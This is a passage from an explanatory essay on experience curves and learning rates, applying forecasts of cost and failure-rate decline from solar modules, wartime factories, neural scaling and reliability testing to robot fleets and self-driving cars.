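The h term comes from future shocks, which would make the forecast uncertain even if the forecaster knew the trend exactly. The h²/m term comes from error in estimating the trend. The estimate is an average of m yearly changes, so its variance is K²/m, and any error in it repeats h times, which multiplies that variance by h². The forecast variance therefore grows in proportion to the horizon at first and eventually in proportion to its square. The second term exceeds the first when the forecast horizon is longer than the period covered by the data.

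Suppose a product's log cost has fallen by 0.10 a year, or roughly 10%. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also tend to be noisier, and their fitted relationship suggests a volatility K of about 0.10 for this product. With five yearly changes and a ten-year horizon, the forecast variance is 0.01 × (10 + 100/5) = 0.30, which gives a standard deviation of 0.55. Two-thirds of the variance comes from error in estimating the trend. Five changes also give only a rough estimate of K, so the 95% range extends 2.78 standard deviations each way instead of the usual 1.96. The central forecast is that the cost will fall to 37% of today's level, but the range runs from 8% to 170%, so the forecaster can't be confident that the product will get cheaper.

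The real range is wider still, because shocks are correlated. A year in which cost falls faster than the trend tends to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond extended the formula to allow for this and chose the correlation strength that best matched the size of their hindcast errors. The table below shows the 95% range for the same product after ten years, as a percentage of today's cost. The correlated range for five changes is approximate, because the extended formula is less exact when m is small.

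| | Five yearly changes | Thirty yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent shocks | 8% to 170% | 17% to 78% |
| Correlated shocks | 5% to 270% | 13% to 100% |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula for forecast errors on 6,391 hindcasts, each made from five yearly changes and looking up to 20 years ahead. With correlated shocks, the formula matched the distribution of the errors and their growth with the horizon. Without the correlation, it predicted squared errors about half as large as the real ones. Using more past data made the forecasts more accurate, at least up to 16 yearly changes, the most they could test properly. At the longest horizons, actual progress was somewhat slower than forecast, though few series were long enough to check this.

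They also published a forecast of solar module prices, using data through 2013, when a watt of capacity cost $0.82. Their formula gives a central price of about $0.25 for 2025, with a 95% range of roughly $0.05 to $1.20, in 2013 dollars. The industry roadmap's price at the end of 2025 is $0.09, or about $0.07 in 2013 dollars. The central forecast was more than three times the actual price, which was still within the range. This is some evidence for the method, but most plausible prices would have fallen within so wide a range.

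The same uncertainty applies to learning rates. Suppose a robot operator has data on five yearly changes in its failure rate, with the same trend and noise as in the example, and its cumulative hours grow by 35% a year. The estimated learning rate is 21%, but the 95% range runs from −6% to 40%, even if the shocks are independent. A rate of −6% would mean that the robots fail more often as they gain experience, while 40% is close to the learning rate for transistors.

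Scaling up a small fleet also makes forecasts less certain. In the Wright's law version of the formula, the part of the variance that comes from the slope depends on how much experience will grow compared with how much it grew in the past. If log experience grows three times as fast during the forecast as it did in the data, that part becomes nine times as large. In the ten-year example, the 95% range would widen from a factor of about 4.6 in each direction to about 46. A few years of results from slowly growing pilot fleets would therefore be very weak evidence of how reliable robots will be after mass deployment.

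The Wright's law version of the formula also assumes that the forecaster knows future output, which is hard to predict. For solar electricity in 2050, Wagenvoort and colleagues give a 90% range of 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a factor of 16. If cumulative output were equally uncertain, solar module prices would be uncertain by a factor of almost three, even if forecasters knew that the learning rate was exactly 23%. Robot fleets are much younger than the solar industry, so forecasts of their operating hours are unlikely to be more precise.

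## Whether accumulated production causes costs to fall

An experience curve can forecast costs well even if experience does nothing to lower them, as long as whatever does lower them keeps pace with production. But a government deciding whether to subsidize a product, or a company deciding whether to deploy more robots, needs to know what extra production would change. If experience isn't the cause, they could pay for the extra production and get little of the improvement the curve predicts.

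### How a curve can appear without learning

Sahal's identity shows one way a false experience curve can arise, since a cost that falls steadily for reasons unrelated to accumulated production will still correlate with any total that grows steadily. *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (Nordhaus, 2014) combines this problem with reverse causation. When a product gets cheaper, people usually buy more of it, so cumulative output grows partly because the cost fell.

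Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, restate Nordhaus's model in a simple form. Cost falls at a rate a each year for reasons unrelated to production, and b is the true experience exponent. Demand grows at a rate d for outside reasons, such as rising incomes, and also rises by ε percent for each 1% fall in price. If price equals cost and everything grows smoothly, a forecaster who plots cost against cumulative output will find

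fitted exponent = (a + bd) / (d + aε)

Suppose b is zero, so nobody learns anything from production. Cost falls at a rate of 0.06 a year, perhaps because another industry keeps improving a material that this one buys. Demand grows at 0.09 a year by itself, and with ε at 1.5 the falling price adds another 0.09, so cumulative output grows at 0.18 a year. The fitted exponent is 0.06/0.18, or one-third, the same exponent that Arrow took from Wright's airplanes, and it implies a learning rate of 21%. A subsidy that multiplied cumulative output by ten would not reduce the cost, although the fitted curve predicts a 54% cut.

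If there is some true learning, the formula usually exaggerates it. When b is 0.15, which means a true learning rate of 10%, the same numbers give a fitted rate of 25%. If learning and outside growth in demand are both zero, the fitted exponent is just 1/ε, and the fitted curve is the demand curve with its axes swapped.

When growth is smooth, adding time to the regression alongside experience does not separate their effects, because the two rise together. The table shows three explanations of the same history, in which experience grew by about 20% a year and cost fell by about 6%. Their predictions differ only if something outside the industry changes how fast experience grows.

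| True learning rate | Outside progress per year | Cost left after ten years if experience grows 6% a year | If it grows 20% | If it grows 43% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 10% | 3% | 66% | 55% | 42% |
| 21% | None | 82% | 55% | 30% |

Real data have some noise, so a regression will produce an estimate, but it is often useless. Lafond and colleagues point out that many of Nordhaus's estimated exponents were far outside any plausible range, and that some changed by more than a factor of ten when the regression included a time trend.

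Records of success and failure, such as a robot operator would have, are open to a similar error. Researchers often test whether organizations learn from failure by relating the chance of success to the number of past successes and failures. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) ran the usual regressions on artificial data that contained no learning and found strongly significant evidence of it. This was partly because the variables were mechanically related, which pushed the estimate away from zero even in random data. Standard significance tests also give too many false positives with this kind of data.

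### Wartime factories

American military production in the Second World War comes close to a fair test of causation, because it rose and fell for reasons that had little to do with cost. Defense spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and orders followed the needs of the battlefield. The government's criteria for placing contracts included price in 1940, but the March 1942 list omitted it. A War Department board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Orders later leveled off and fell, which weakened the usual correlation between cumulative output and time.

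Production of Ford's M-20 armored car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the labor needed per car kept falling. This is evidence against Goddard's view that only the current scale of production matters. (Mishina found the opposite at Boeing's bomber plant in Seattle, where productivity stopped improving once production slowed.) But a simple time trend could also explain the fall in labor per armored car, so Lafond and colleagues needed data on many products with different production schedules to separate the effect of experience from that of time.

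They assembled three datasets. The first has 152 monthly series of labor hours per unit: 124 for aircraft, 23 from Ford's archives and 5 for ships. The second has an early and a late unit cost for 523 military products, taken partly from a formerly classified handbook that one of the researchers found in the National Archives. The third has ten price indices for branches of the War Department, and they used seven of these in the main regression. They related the change in log cost to the change in log experience, plus a constant for the decline that would have happened without new experience.

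Converted to learning rates, their estimates are:

| Data | Learning rate if experience is the only cause | Learning rate with a time trend included | Share of cost decline due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor hours, 152 series | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs, 523 products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, 7 series | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and outside progress contributed roughly equally. The labor data are the best evidence for a real effect of experience, since the estimate hardly changes when a time trend is added to the regression. The contract prices are much weaker evidence, because their learning rate is not statistically distinguishable from zero with a time trend included and disappears if each branch can have its own trend. The results also depend on how much factories had made of each product before the war, which the researchers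 had to estimate for the cost and price data. Under a wide range of assumptions, the share due to time stayed below about 70%.

The broadest dataset has the lowest learning rate, 4%. The labor series have higher rates partly because most are for aircraft, which improved unusually fast. Labor hours can also fall because a factory buys more machinery, which adds to its costs. The time trend in the labor data is 2.2% a month, or about 23% a year, which is hard to explain by ordinary technical progress and probably reflects wartime investment in plants.

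Lafond and colleagues had no monthly figures for research on each product, so their measure of experience includes any research or reorganization that grew with a product's output, as well as what workers learned on the job. The study is good evidence that a surge in demand can lower costs, but it can't show how.

### Research that follows sales

Company records can help show why costs fall. In *What's Experience Got to Do With It?*, Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000) estimated learning curves for 221 specialty chemicals made by one large American company, then used its cost and research records and its staff's knowledge to find out why some costs had fallen faster than others. Cost and experience were most strongly related for products the company had deliberately worked on, mainly through research on the production process. That research generally did not start from production experience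 or draw on it.

Cumulative output still mattered, because the company expected products that had sold well to keep selling well. A project that costs $1 million and saves 10 cents per kilogram pays for itself only if the company goes on to make more than 10 million kilograms, so a manager will approve it for a high-volume chemical and reject it for a low-volume one. Costs then fall fastest for the products with the most accumulated output, even if workers learn nothing from making them.

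In this account, expected sales lead to lower costs, and past output is mostly a sign of expected sales. Running a plant for longer would not lower costs if the company planned to close it. A product with almost no production history could improve quickly if the company expected a large market and invested accordingly. The evidence comes from a single company, but robot companies have the same incentive, and investors already pay for research on robots that have barely begun to work.

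### What made solar modules cheaper

Another approach is to break a product's cost into its components and see which ones changed. Nemet (2005) did this for solar modules in *Technical Change in Photovoltaics and the Applicability of the Learning Curve Model*, an early version of *Beyond the learning curve* (2006). The factors that had lowered the price of modules most had little to do with production experience, even though cumulative output accounted for 98.5% of the variation in the logarithm of price (R² = 0.985).

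*Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) extended the analysis to 2012 with a more careful model. The model adds up the costs of silicon, other materials and running the factory, then divides the total by the power of the modules that pass inspection. The modeled cost fell from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $1.08 in 2012.

The effects of the individual causes don't add up to the total decline, because they multiply. If the price of silicon halves and modules become twice as efficient, the silicon cost per watt falls by 75%, although each change alone would have cut it by 50%. Kavlak and colleagues divide the total in proportion to the logarithm of each change, so they would attribute half of this decline to each. The percentages in the table are shares of the total decline in dollars per watt.

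| Cause | Nemet, 1980–2001 | Kavlak and colleagues, 1980–2001 | Kavlak and colleagues, 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger factories | 43% | 8% | 11% |
| Module efficiency | 30% | 24% | 23% |
| Price of silicon | 12% | 18% | 16% |
| Less silicon used | 3% | 15% | 14% |
| Larger wafers | 3% | 11% | 11% |
| Fewer rejects | 2% | 7% | 7% |
| Other materials | Not included | 22% | 21% |
| Remainder | 7% | −5% | −4% |

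The two studies disagree most about the effect of factory size. Nemet applied savings from scale to the whole cost of a module, while Kavlak and colleagues applied them only to costs such as labor, electricity and equipment. They also measured factory output in modules instead of watts, so that a gain in efficiency would not also count as an increase in factory size. Their lower estimate of the effect is probably closer to the truth for the early decades. After 2001, when a typical factory grew from 13 to 1,000 megawatts a year, they attribute 36% of the decline in cost to factory size.

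They then assigned each improvement to the activity they thought had produced it. They attributed 59% of the cost decline from 1980 to 2012 to research and development, 22% to economies of scale, and only 7% to learning by doing. The remaining 12% or so came mostly from cheaper silicon, which the solar industry owed to chipmakers. Learning by doing here means small improvements from repeating routine production, and the 7% came from fewer rejects. Routine production may also have helped factories use less silicon and make larger wafers. Even if it were the only cause of both improvements, learning by doing would account for only about 32% of the decline.

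Nemet's evidence suggests that most gains in solar cell efficiency came from research. University and government programs made 10 of the 16 advances in record laboratory cell efficiency since 1980, though they had produced a trivial share of the world's solar cells.

Nemet also found that technical factors explain less than half of the early price decline, which was about two-thirds between 1975 and 1979. Most of the rest came from a change in customers. Satellites made up 96% of the market in 1974 but only 36% in 1979, and satellite modules cost more than twice as much per watt as modules used on the ground. The average price of a robot could fall in the same way if sales shifted from research laboratories to buyers of simpler machines.

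Building solar panels did a good deal to make them cheaper. A growing market gave companies a reason to build large factories and pay for research. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies that expanded the market contributed about 60% of the decline in cost, counting scale, learning by doing and half of the research. Counting half is a rough assumption, based on companies and governments having spent similar amounts on research. If company research had achieved nothing, the figure would still be about a third.

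### What extra robot-hours would achieve

If research and scale produced much of the past improvement in a robot fleet, extra operating hours alone would achieve less than the fitted curve implies. In the earlier example of an imaginary fleet, cumulative hours double every year and the failure rate falls by 20%. Suppose its operator adds enough robots to increase cumulative hours eightfold in a year, which is three doublings instead of one. The fitted curve implies that the failure rate would fall by 49%. If half of the past improvement came from research that continues at its old pace, the rate would fall by 36%. If all of it came from research, the rate would fall by the usual 20%.

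The difference is much larger for ambitious targets, because halving the exponent squares the factor by which experience must grow. If the fitted learning rate is 20% but experience caused only half of the improvement and the other causes stop, cutting failures to a tenth would take about 1.6 million times as much experience, instead of the 1,300 times implied by the fitted rate.

The fitted curve could still be a good forecast if research keeps growing with the fleet, which is plausible when robot sales pay for the research. It would be a poor guide for a company that cut its engineering staff and relied on a large fleet to keep improving, or for a government that subsidized purchases of a finished design. It could also underestimate the progress of a laboratory that made a breakthrough with only a few robots.

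The 7% figure for solar modules doesn't carry over directly to robots because robots, unlike solar panels, can learn from their own recorded work. Robot developers can test the effect of experience more directly than factories could. They can train the same algorithm on half of the recorded hours and then on all of them, and compare the failure rates on the same hardware. Research progress is identical for both versions, so a consistent difference between them must come from the extra data. The test would not measure what engineers learn by watching the robots fail.

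## Why learning curves take the form they do, and the effect of rare events

Researchers have derived the power law in Wright's law from the search for better designs, from practice, and from the way a learner encounters new situations. Each mechanism can produce a learning rate of about 20%, but they suggest different ways to make robots improve faster.

### Searching for better designs

In 1986 the economist John Muth explained the experience curve as the result of random search. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) summarizes his idea that workers on the shop floor try new techniques more or less at random and keep the ones that lower costs. As the process gets better, improvements become harder to find.

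In the simplest version, a process has a cost c between 0 and 1, and a new technique is equally likely to cost anything in that range. The chance that it is cheaper than the current one is therefore c. If it is cheaper, it costs half as much on average. The expected fall in cost per attempt is

c × c/2 = c²/2

Once the cost has halved, improvements are half as frequent and half as large, so progress is a quarter as fast. The average cost after t attempts is 1/(1 + t), so it falls to 0.01 after 99 attempts. After many attempts, each doubling of their number roughly halves the cost. This learning rate of 50% is much higher than the rates for airplanes or solar modules.

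*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) extended the model to designs whose parts affect one another. A designer picks a part at random and changes it, which also changes the costs of the parts that depend on it. The designer keeps the change only if the d parts affected, including the one picked, cost less in total than before. If a cheaper motor needs a new bracket and a new controller, d is 3. Halving the cost of the group makes the next improvement about 2^d times less likely, rather than 2 times less likely as in the original model.

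The experience exponent in this model is

b = 1/(γd)

where γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single part, and equals 1 in the simple case above. The learning rate is 50% when γd is 1, 29% when it is 2, 21% when it is 3 and 13% when it is 5. The total number of parts doesn't affect the slope, only how long the curve takes to settle into it.

In real designs, some parts interact with more of their neighbors than others do, and the part that is hardest to improve eventually accounts for most of the cost. If there is a single bottleneck, the cost stays flat for long stretches and occasionally drops by a large amount. If several parts are equally hard to improve, their drops average out and the cost falls more smoothly. A robot whose hands are much harder to improve than the rest of it might therefore make no visible progress for years and then improve suddenly.

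Many industries have learning rates near 20%, which would imply that γd is about 3 for a typical technology. This is weak support for the model, because γ is hard to measure and d depends on how finely one divides a design into parts. The model also relates cost to the number of attempts at improvement, which may not rise in proportion to output. Under the model, a factory that doubled its output without trying anything new would not lower its costs.

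Random search is a better description of how engineers improve robot hardware than of how a robot policy learns. A policy is usually a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which depend so heavily on one another that random changes would hardly ever help. Training instead calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the error.

### Practice and averaging

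People who practice a task also improve quickly at first and then more slowly. According to the power law of practice, which Snoddy proposed in the 1920s, the time a task takes falls in a straight line as the number of attempts rises, when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. Crossman applied the law to cigar rolling in 1959. For decades psychologists treated it as a fact about how individuals learn.

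Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort challenged that interpretation in *The Power Law Repealed* (2000), finding that an exponential curve usually fits an individual's data better. An exponential learner removes a constant fraction of the remaining excess time with each attempt, so the logarithm of the excess falls in a straight line against the number of attempts itself. The power law can appear when researchers average over many people. Fast learners soon have little left to gain, after which the average mostly reflects the slow learners and falls more and more slowly.

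Novikov (2026) works out one such case in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*. If individual learning speeds follow a gamma distribution with shape parameter s, the average falls as (1 + qt)^(-s), where t is the amount of practice and q is a constant. If s is one-third, the average eventually follows a power law with a learning rate of 21%, although no individual in the group follows one.

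A robot operator could produce the same effect by pooling the failure rates of different tasks. The pooled curve might follow Wright's law while each task's failure rate fell exponentially at its own speed. A forecaster who applied the pooled slope to one task would then underestimate how quickly its failures would disappear.

### Running out of new situations

The explanation that fits robots most directly is that a machine fails when it meets a situation it has not yet mastered. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) analyzed the simplest learner of this kind, which only memorizes. A robot that learned this way would fail the first time it met a situation and never fail in it again.

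Suppose situation k has probability p(k) of being the next one the robot meets. The chance that the robot has not met it in n encounters is (1 − p(k))^n. The robot fails on its next encounter if the situation that comes up is one it has never met, so its failure rate is

F(n) = sum over all k of p(k) (1 − p(k))^n

The shape of the curve depends entirely on the probabilities. If there are m equally common situations, each has probability 1/m, and

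F(n) = (1 − 1/m)^n ≈ e^(-n/m)

The failure rate falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. With 1,000 situations, the robot fails 37% of the time after 1,000 encounters and about 0.005% of the time after 10,000.

Most environments have a few common situations and a long tail, a large set of situations that are each rare but together account for a substantial share of failures. Hutter represents this with a Zipf distribution, named after a linguist who studied word frequencies:

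p(k) = c / k^(1+a)

Here k is the situation's rank from most to least common, c is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and a is a positive number. A smaller a means a heavier tail.

The failure rate follows from two steps. After n encounters, the robot has almost certainly met the situations much more common than one in n, and has probably not met those much rarer. The boundary lies near the rank K at which p(K) = 1/n, so

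K = (cn)^(1/(1+a))

The remaining failures come from the situations beyond K. Adding up their probabilities, with an integral in place of the sum, gives approximately

F(n) ≈ (c/a) K^(-a)

which is proportional to n^(-a/(1+a)). This is Wright's law with b = a/(1+a). The sharp boundary is a simplification, but the full calculation gives the same exponent with a slightly different constant.

If a is 1, b is 1/2, and the learning rate is 1 − 2^(-1/2), or 29%. If a is 0.5, b is 1/3, and the learning rate is 21%, the same rate Arrow took from Wright's airplanes. The table uses the full calculation to compare failure rates in three environments.

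| Encounters so far | 1,000 equally common situations | Zipf, a = 1 | Zipf, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 6.9% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 2.2% | 9.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.7% | 4.4% |
| 1,000,000 | Practically zero | 0.07% | 0.9% |

The Zipf environments are easier at first because a few situations make up most of the work. When a is 1, the most common situation accounts for 61% of encounters. They are harder later because new situations keep appearing.

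Making the tail lighter helps only up to a point. Even if each situation is half as common as the one before it, Hutter's formula gives an exponent of about 1, which means error roughly halves with each doubling of experience. In the long run, a learner that only memorizes can't do better than that in an environment that never runs out of new situations. If the number of situations is finite, error eventually falls exponentially instead of following a power law. Hutter found this with the words in a book, where a power law fits reasonably well at first but the true error later falls faster. A robot in a warehouse with a fixed catalog of products might reach that stage, but a robot on public streets probably would not.

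### Evidence for the model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a similar model in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* to explain scaling laws, the measured relationships between a learned model's error and its data, size or computation. They suppose that a neural network's knowledge consists of discrete skills, and that the network learns the most frequently useful ones first.

They tested this on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to work out whether three particular binary digits, hidden among 100, contained an odd or an even number of ones. The subtasks' frequencies followed a Zipf distribution with a equal to 0.4, for which the predicted exponent is 0.29, meaning that error falls by 18% with each doubling of the data. The networks learned each subtask fairly suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, and their average error fell smoothly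 along approximately the predicted line.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues found that some predictions improved suddenly as models got larger, but most improved gradually, perhaps because each of these depends on many skills. Their estimate of how often models use different skills roughly matched the observed scaling law, though they call this result tentative.

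*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) examines AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. In Connect Four and Pentago, the frequencies of the positions it reached followed a power law. AlphaZero's situation is closer to a robot's because its choices affect which situations it encounters.

Novikov reports that he and a colleague derived the same formula from debugging, assembly and repair work, independently of the research on neural networks. He concludes that the shape of a learning curve mainly reflects the environment, and only secondarily the learner. A robot that needs ten encounters to master a situation, instead of one, needs about ten times as much experience to reach any given failure rate, but the slope of its learning curve is the same. Moving the robot from a factory to people's homes could change the slope even if its software stayed the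 same.

This makes the theory testable. An operator could sort recorded situations into types, count how often each occurs, estimate a, and predict the learning rate before the robots have improved. Inferring a from the learning rate alone, such as concluding from a 21% rate that a is 0.5, would be unreliable, since Novikov shows that differences among learners can produce the same curve as a long tail of situations.

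### Forgetting and generalization

Retraining a policy on new situations can also damage what it learned before. In Novikov's version with forgetting, a robot that encounters a situation it has not mastered learns it with probability w, and a robot that encounters one it has mastered forgets it with probability u. The share of encounters the robot can handle levels off at w/(w + u). If w is 0.9 and u is 0.01, the failure rate never falls below about 1.1%.

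A more important limitation is that the basic model leaves out generalization, which lets one experience cover many situations. A robot that has learned to grip a wet glass may also do better with a wet plate it has never seen. Hutter calls his model "totally unrealistic" as an account of deep learning, though he thinks it captures a true reason for the observed scaling laws.

Generalization does not necessarily make the curve steeper. If the robot treats similar situations as one type, and the types stay the same as it gains experience, the model still applies with types in place of situations. The slope then depends on how common each type is. But a learner with more data may discover broader types, so that each new lesson applies to more situations than the last. Its failures could then fall faster than expected from the frequencies of individual situations.

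*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) analyzes a learner that infers rules instead of memorizing cases. The simplest version of its data has L levels of structure, with v possible symbols at each level and m interchangeable ways to write each symbol. The learning curve is S-shaped, and improvement is fastest at around v × m^L examples, or about 10,000 if v and m are both 10 and L is 3. Before then, the learner has too little data to work out the rules, so a forecaster who extrapolated from its early progress would badly underestimate its later improvement.

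Robots probably both memorize and generalize. Experiments that measure how robots' errors change with the amount of training data reflect both effects, so they are a better guide to the slope than the theory alone.

### Why each hour teaches less

A robot that learns from its failures in deployment has fewer to learn from as it improves. In the Zipf environment with a equal to 1, it fails about once every 145 encounters after 10,000 encounters, and about once every 1,450 after a million. The 990,000 encounters in between provide 99 times as much experience as the first 10,000, but only nine times as many failures.

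Each failure also becomes less useful. Hutter shows that after n encounters, most remaining failures come from situations that occur about once every n encounters, so mastering one of them lowers the failure rate by only about 1/n. Since the robot meets new situations at rate F, the improvement per encounter is proportional to F/n:

dF/dn = −bF/n

The solution is F proportional to n^(-b), the same power law as before.

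Rare events are also hard to learn from when they do occur. Liu and Feng (2024) call this the "curse of rarity" in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. They point out that dangerous events can be more than a million times rarer than ordinary ones. Existing methods for training on unbalanced data usually handle ratios of less than 1,000.

Part of the problem is statistical. A neural network learns by computing a change to its parameters from each of many examples and averaging those changes. Suppose that only a fraction r of the examples are dangerous, and that the ordinary examples add noise but don't push the parameters in any consistent direction. Liu and Feng prove that, under some further assumptions, including the ordinary examples makes the variance of the average at least 1/r times as large. If r is one in a million, the network needs about a million times as much data to estimate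 the right change equally well.

The proof assumes that an ordinary example adds about as much noise as a dangerous one. Liu and Feng consider this assumption most plausible early in training. A network that already handles ordinary driving well should get less noise from ordinary examples, so the penalty is probably smaller for a mature system.

### Collecting or simulating rare events

If rare events carry most of the information, an operator can try to collect more of them. Novikov calculates how much this helps when a developer can choose the training examples. He considers four situations that make up 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the work, and a learner that masters a situation after one example. With 20 examples drawn in those proportions, the learner would fail 2.4% of the time on average. If each example were equally likely to come from any of the four situations, it would fail 0.3% of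 the time.

With only two examples, equal treatment raises the failure rate from 43% to 56%, and the best plan leaves out the two rarest situations. Targeted collection helps once the learner has covered the common cases. A developer with a complete list of situations could even change the learning curve from a power law to an exponential by training on all of them equally. In practice, nobody has a complete list, and the missing situations are likely to be the rare ones.

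Identifying rare events in recorded data is also difficult. In an earlier version of their paper, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), Liu and Feng argue that a car needs to learn from near misses it handled correctly as well as from crashes. Tesla has proposed running its software in the background while a person drives and recording when the software's choices differ from the driver's, but Liu and Feng found no published details of how well this works.

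Another approach is to predict how likely each moment is to lead to a dangerous event. *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that existing predictors tend either to raise too many false alarms or to miss dangerous events. Its method trains a predictor in stages, increasing the share of dangerous examples in the data at each stage.

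Simulation lets developers create dangerous situations without hurting anyone. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) uses it to estimate the probability that a car comes too close to a collision under normal traffic conditions. The paper argues that proving a car behaves correctly is infeasible because "correct" is so hard to define. For example, a car might have to run a red light to avoid an out-of-control truck coming from behind.

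A simulator can produce dangerous events more often than they really occur and then correct for this by giving each one less weight. But the weights can vary so much in complex traffic that the estimates become unreliable, and Liu and Feng note that many methods handle only short scenes with a few moving objects. Errors in how simulated pedestrians and drivers behave can also make a car look safer or more dangerous than it is. And a robot can't learn from a simulator about a kind of situation that neither the simulator's designers nor its data include.

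Better generalization would reduce the need for rare examples. Liu and Feng observe that people typically learn to drive with less than 100 hours of training, and they suggest that large models trained on text and images could give cars similar background knowledge. (The comparison flatters people somewhat, because a new driver has already spent years watching how people and objects move.)

They also suggest making dangerous events less common, for instance by using roadside sensors to show cars what is around a corner. A robot operator could similarly slow its robots down or keep them out of difficult places, though this would not improve the policy itself.

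### Proving that failures are rare

A robot can become very reliable before anyone can show that it is. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would need to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013.

If a car's fatality rate per mile is F, the chance that it drives n miles without a fatality is (1 − F)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than F, testers need enough miles that a car with that rate would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

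(1 − F)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3/F

For the human fatality rate, this gives 275 million miles without a fatality. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. One fatality along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Answering stricter questions takes much more driving. Estimating a fatality rate near the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If cars' true fatality rate is 20% lower than people's, an 80% chance of showing that they are safer would take 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if the rate is only 5% lower. More common events take less driving to study. Cars would need only 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that their injury rate was no higher than the human rate for reported injuries.

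A robot that learns by memorizing needs more experience to reach a low failure rate than to demonstrate it. In the Zipf environment with a equal to 1, it needs about 48 million encounters to get its failure rate down to one in 10,000, but only about 30,000 encounters without a failure to demonstrate that rate. Halving the target failure rate doubles the testing required and quadruples the learning. Demonstrating the rate is more likely to limit progress for a robot that acquired most of its skill through simulation or generalization and has little operating experience.

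Learning can also make safety harder to prove. The 275-million-mile calculation assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same, but a fleet that learns keeps changing its software. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would need over six months to cover 275 million miles. If the operator updated the software every month, each version would drive less than a sixth of that distance.

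Evidence from before road testing can reduce the number of test miles required. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, repeated the calculation for testers who already had some confidence that the cars were 100 times safer than human drivers. If the testers were 90% confident, 69 million miles without a fatality would be enough. If they were only 10% confident, they would need 476 million. This confidence needs a basis, such as simulation or a separate safety system simple enough for engineers to verify.

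*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a message from Lorenzo Strigini, one of Zhao's coauthors, who still considers Kalra and Paddock's conclusion correct if miles driven are the only evidence. Waiting for that much evidence could also delay improvements in safety. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) raises the possibility that the cars would become as safe as an average human driver sooner if people allowed them on the road earlier, which could save more lives overall. But a crash by a car that wasn't ready could also anger the public enough to stop the industry, and the cars would then lose the driving they were supposed to learn from.

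## Records of reliability and performance in earlier machines

Wright measured experience by the number of airplanes built, but forecasting robot reliability requires knowing how reliability changes as machines accumulate hours of use. Reliability engineers have kept records of this since the 1960s. Many of these records follow a power law, with learning rates close to the ones Wright found for labor.

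### Failures during testing

Duane (1964), in *Learning Curve Approach to Reliability Monitoring*, compared several complex machines during their development and found that they became more reliable at "remarkably similar rates". They included aircraft generators, hydro-mechanical devices and a jet engine, according to a manual from SaRS, the UK's Safety and Reliability Society. On logarithmic axes, the number of failures per hour since testing began fell in a roughly straight line as test hours accumulated. If n is the number of failures in the first T hours and A is a constant,

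n/T = A T^(-b)

As with average costs, the machine's current failure rate is (1 − b) times this running average.

*Duane plots*, from the engineering handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, gives a slope b between 0.3 and 0.6 for virtually all tests meant to improve reliability, equivalent to learning rates of 19 to 34%. The low end is typical of an inexperienced team or a machine that fails in many poorly understood ways, and the high end is close to the best that engineers have achieved. Improvement therefore depends on how well people respond to failures as well as on how long the machine runs.

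In NIST's worked example, a machine fails eight times in a 1,500-hour test, after 33, 76, 145, 347, 555, 811, 1,212 and 1,499 hours. The average time between failures is 1,500/8, or about 188 hours. The estimated b is 0.437, a learning rate of 26%, so by the end of the test the machine should average 188/(1 − 0.437), or about 333 hours, between failures. If the trend continued, the machine would need about 18,600 hours of testing in total to reach an average of 1,000 hours between failures. It would need about 9,400 hours if b were 0.6 after the first 1,500 hours, and 59,000 if b were 0.3.

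In the 1970s Larry Crow, of the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA), turned Duane's line into a statistical model. The Crow-AMSAA model treats failures as random events whose rate falls as a power of test time, so an engineer can calculate how uncertain the slope is. For NIST's eight failures, the 95% range for the learning rate is about −12% to 39%, which includes zero, so eight failures are too few to establish that the machine improved.

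Duane's relationship describes a program in which engineers find the cause of each failure and change the design to prevent it. If they only repair the machine, b is zero, and failures continue at the same average rate (or faster, once parts wear out). The National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015) notes that the usual reliability estimate applies to the machine at the end of its last test and generally leaves out later fixes.

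### When the improvement stops

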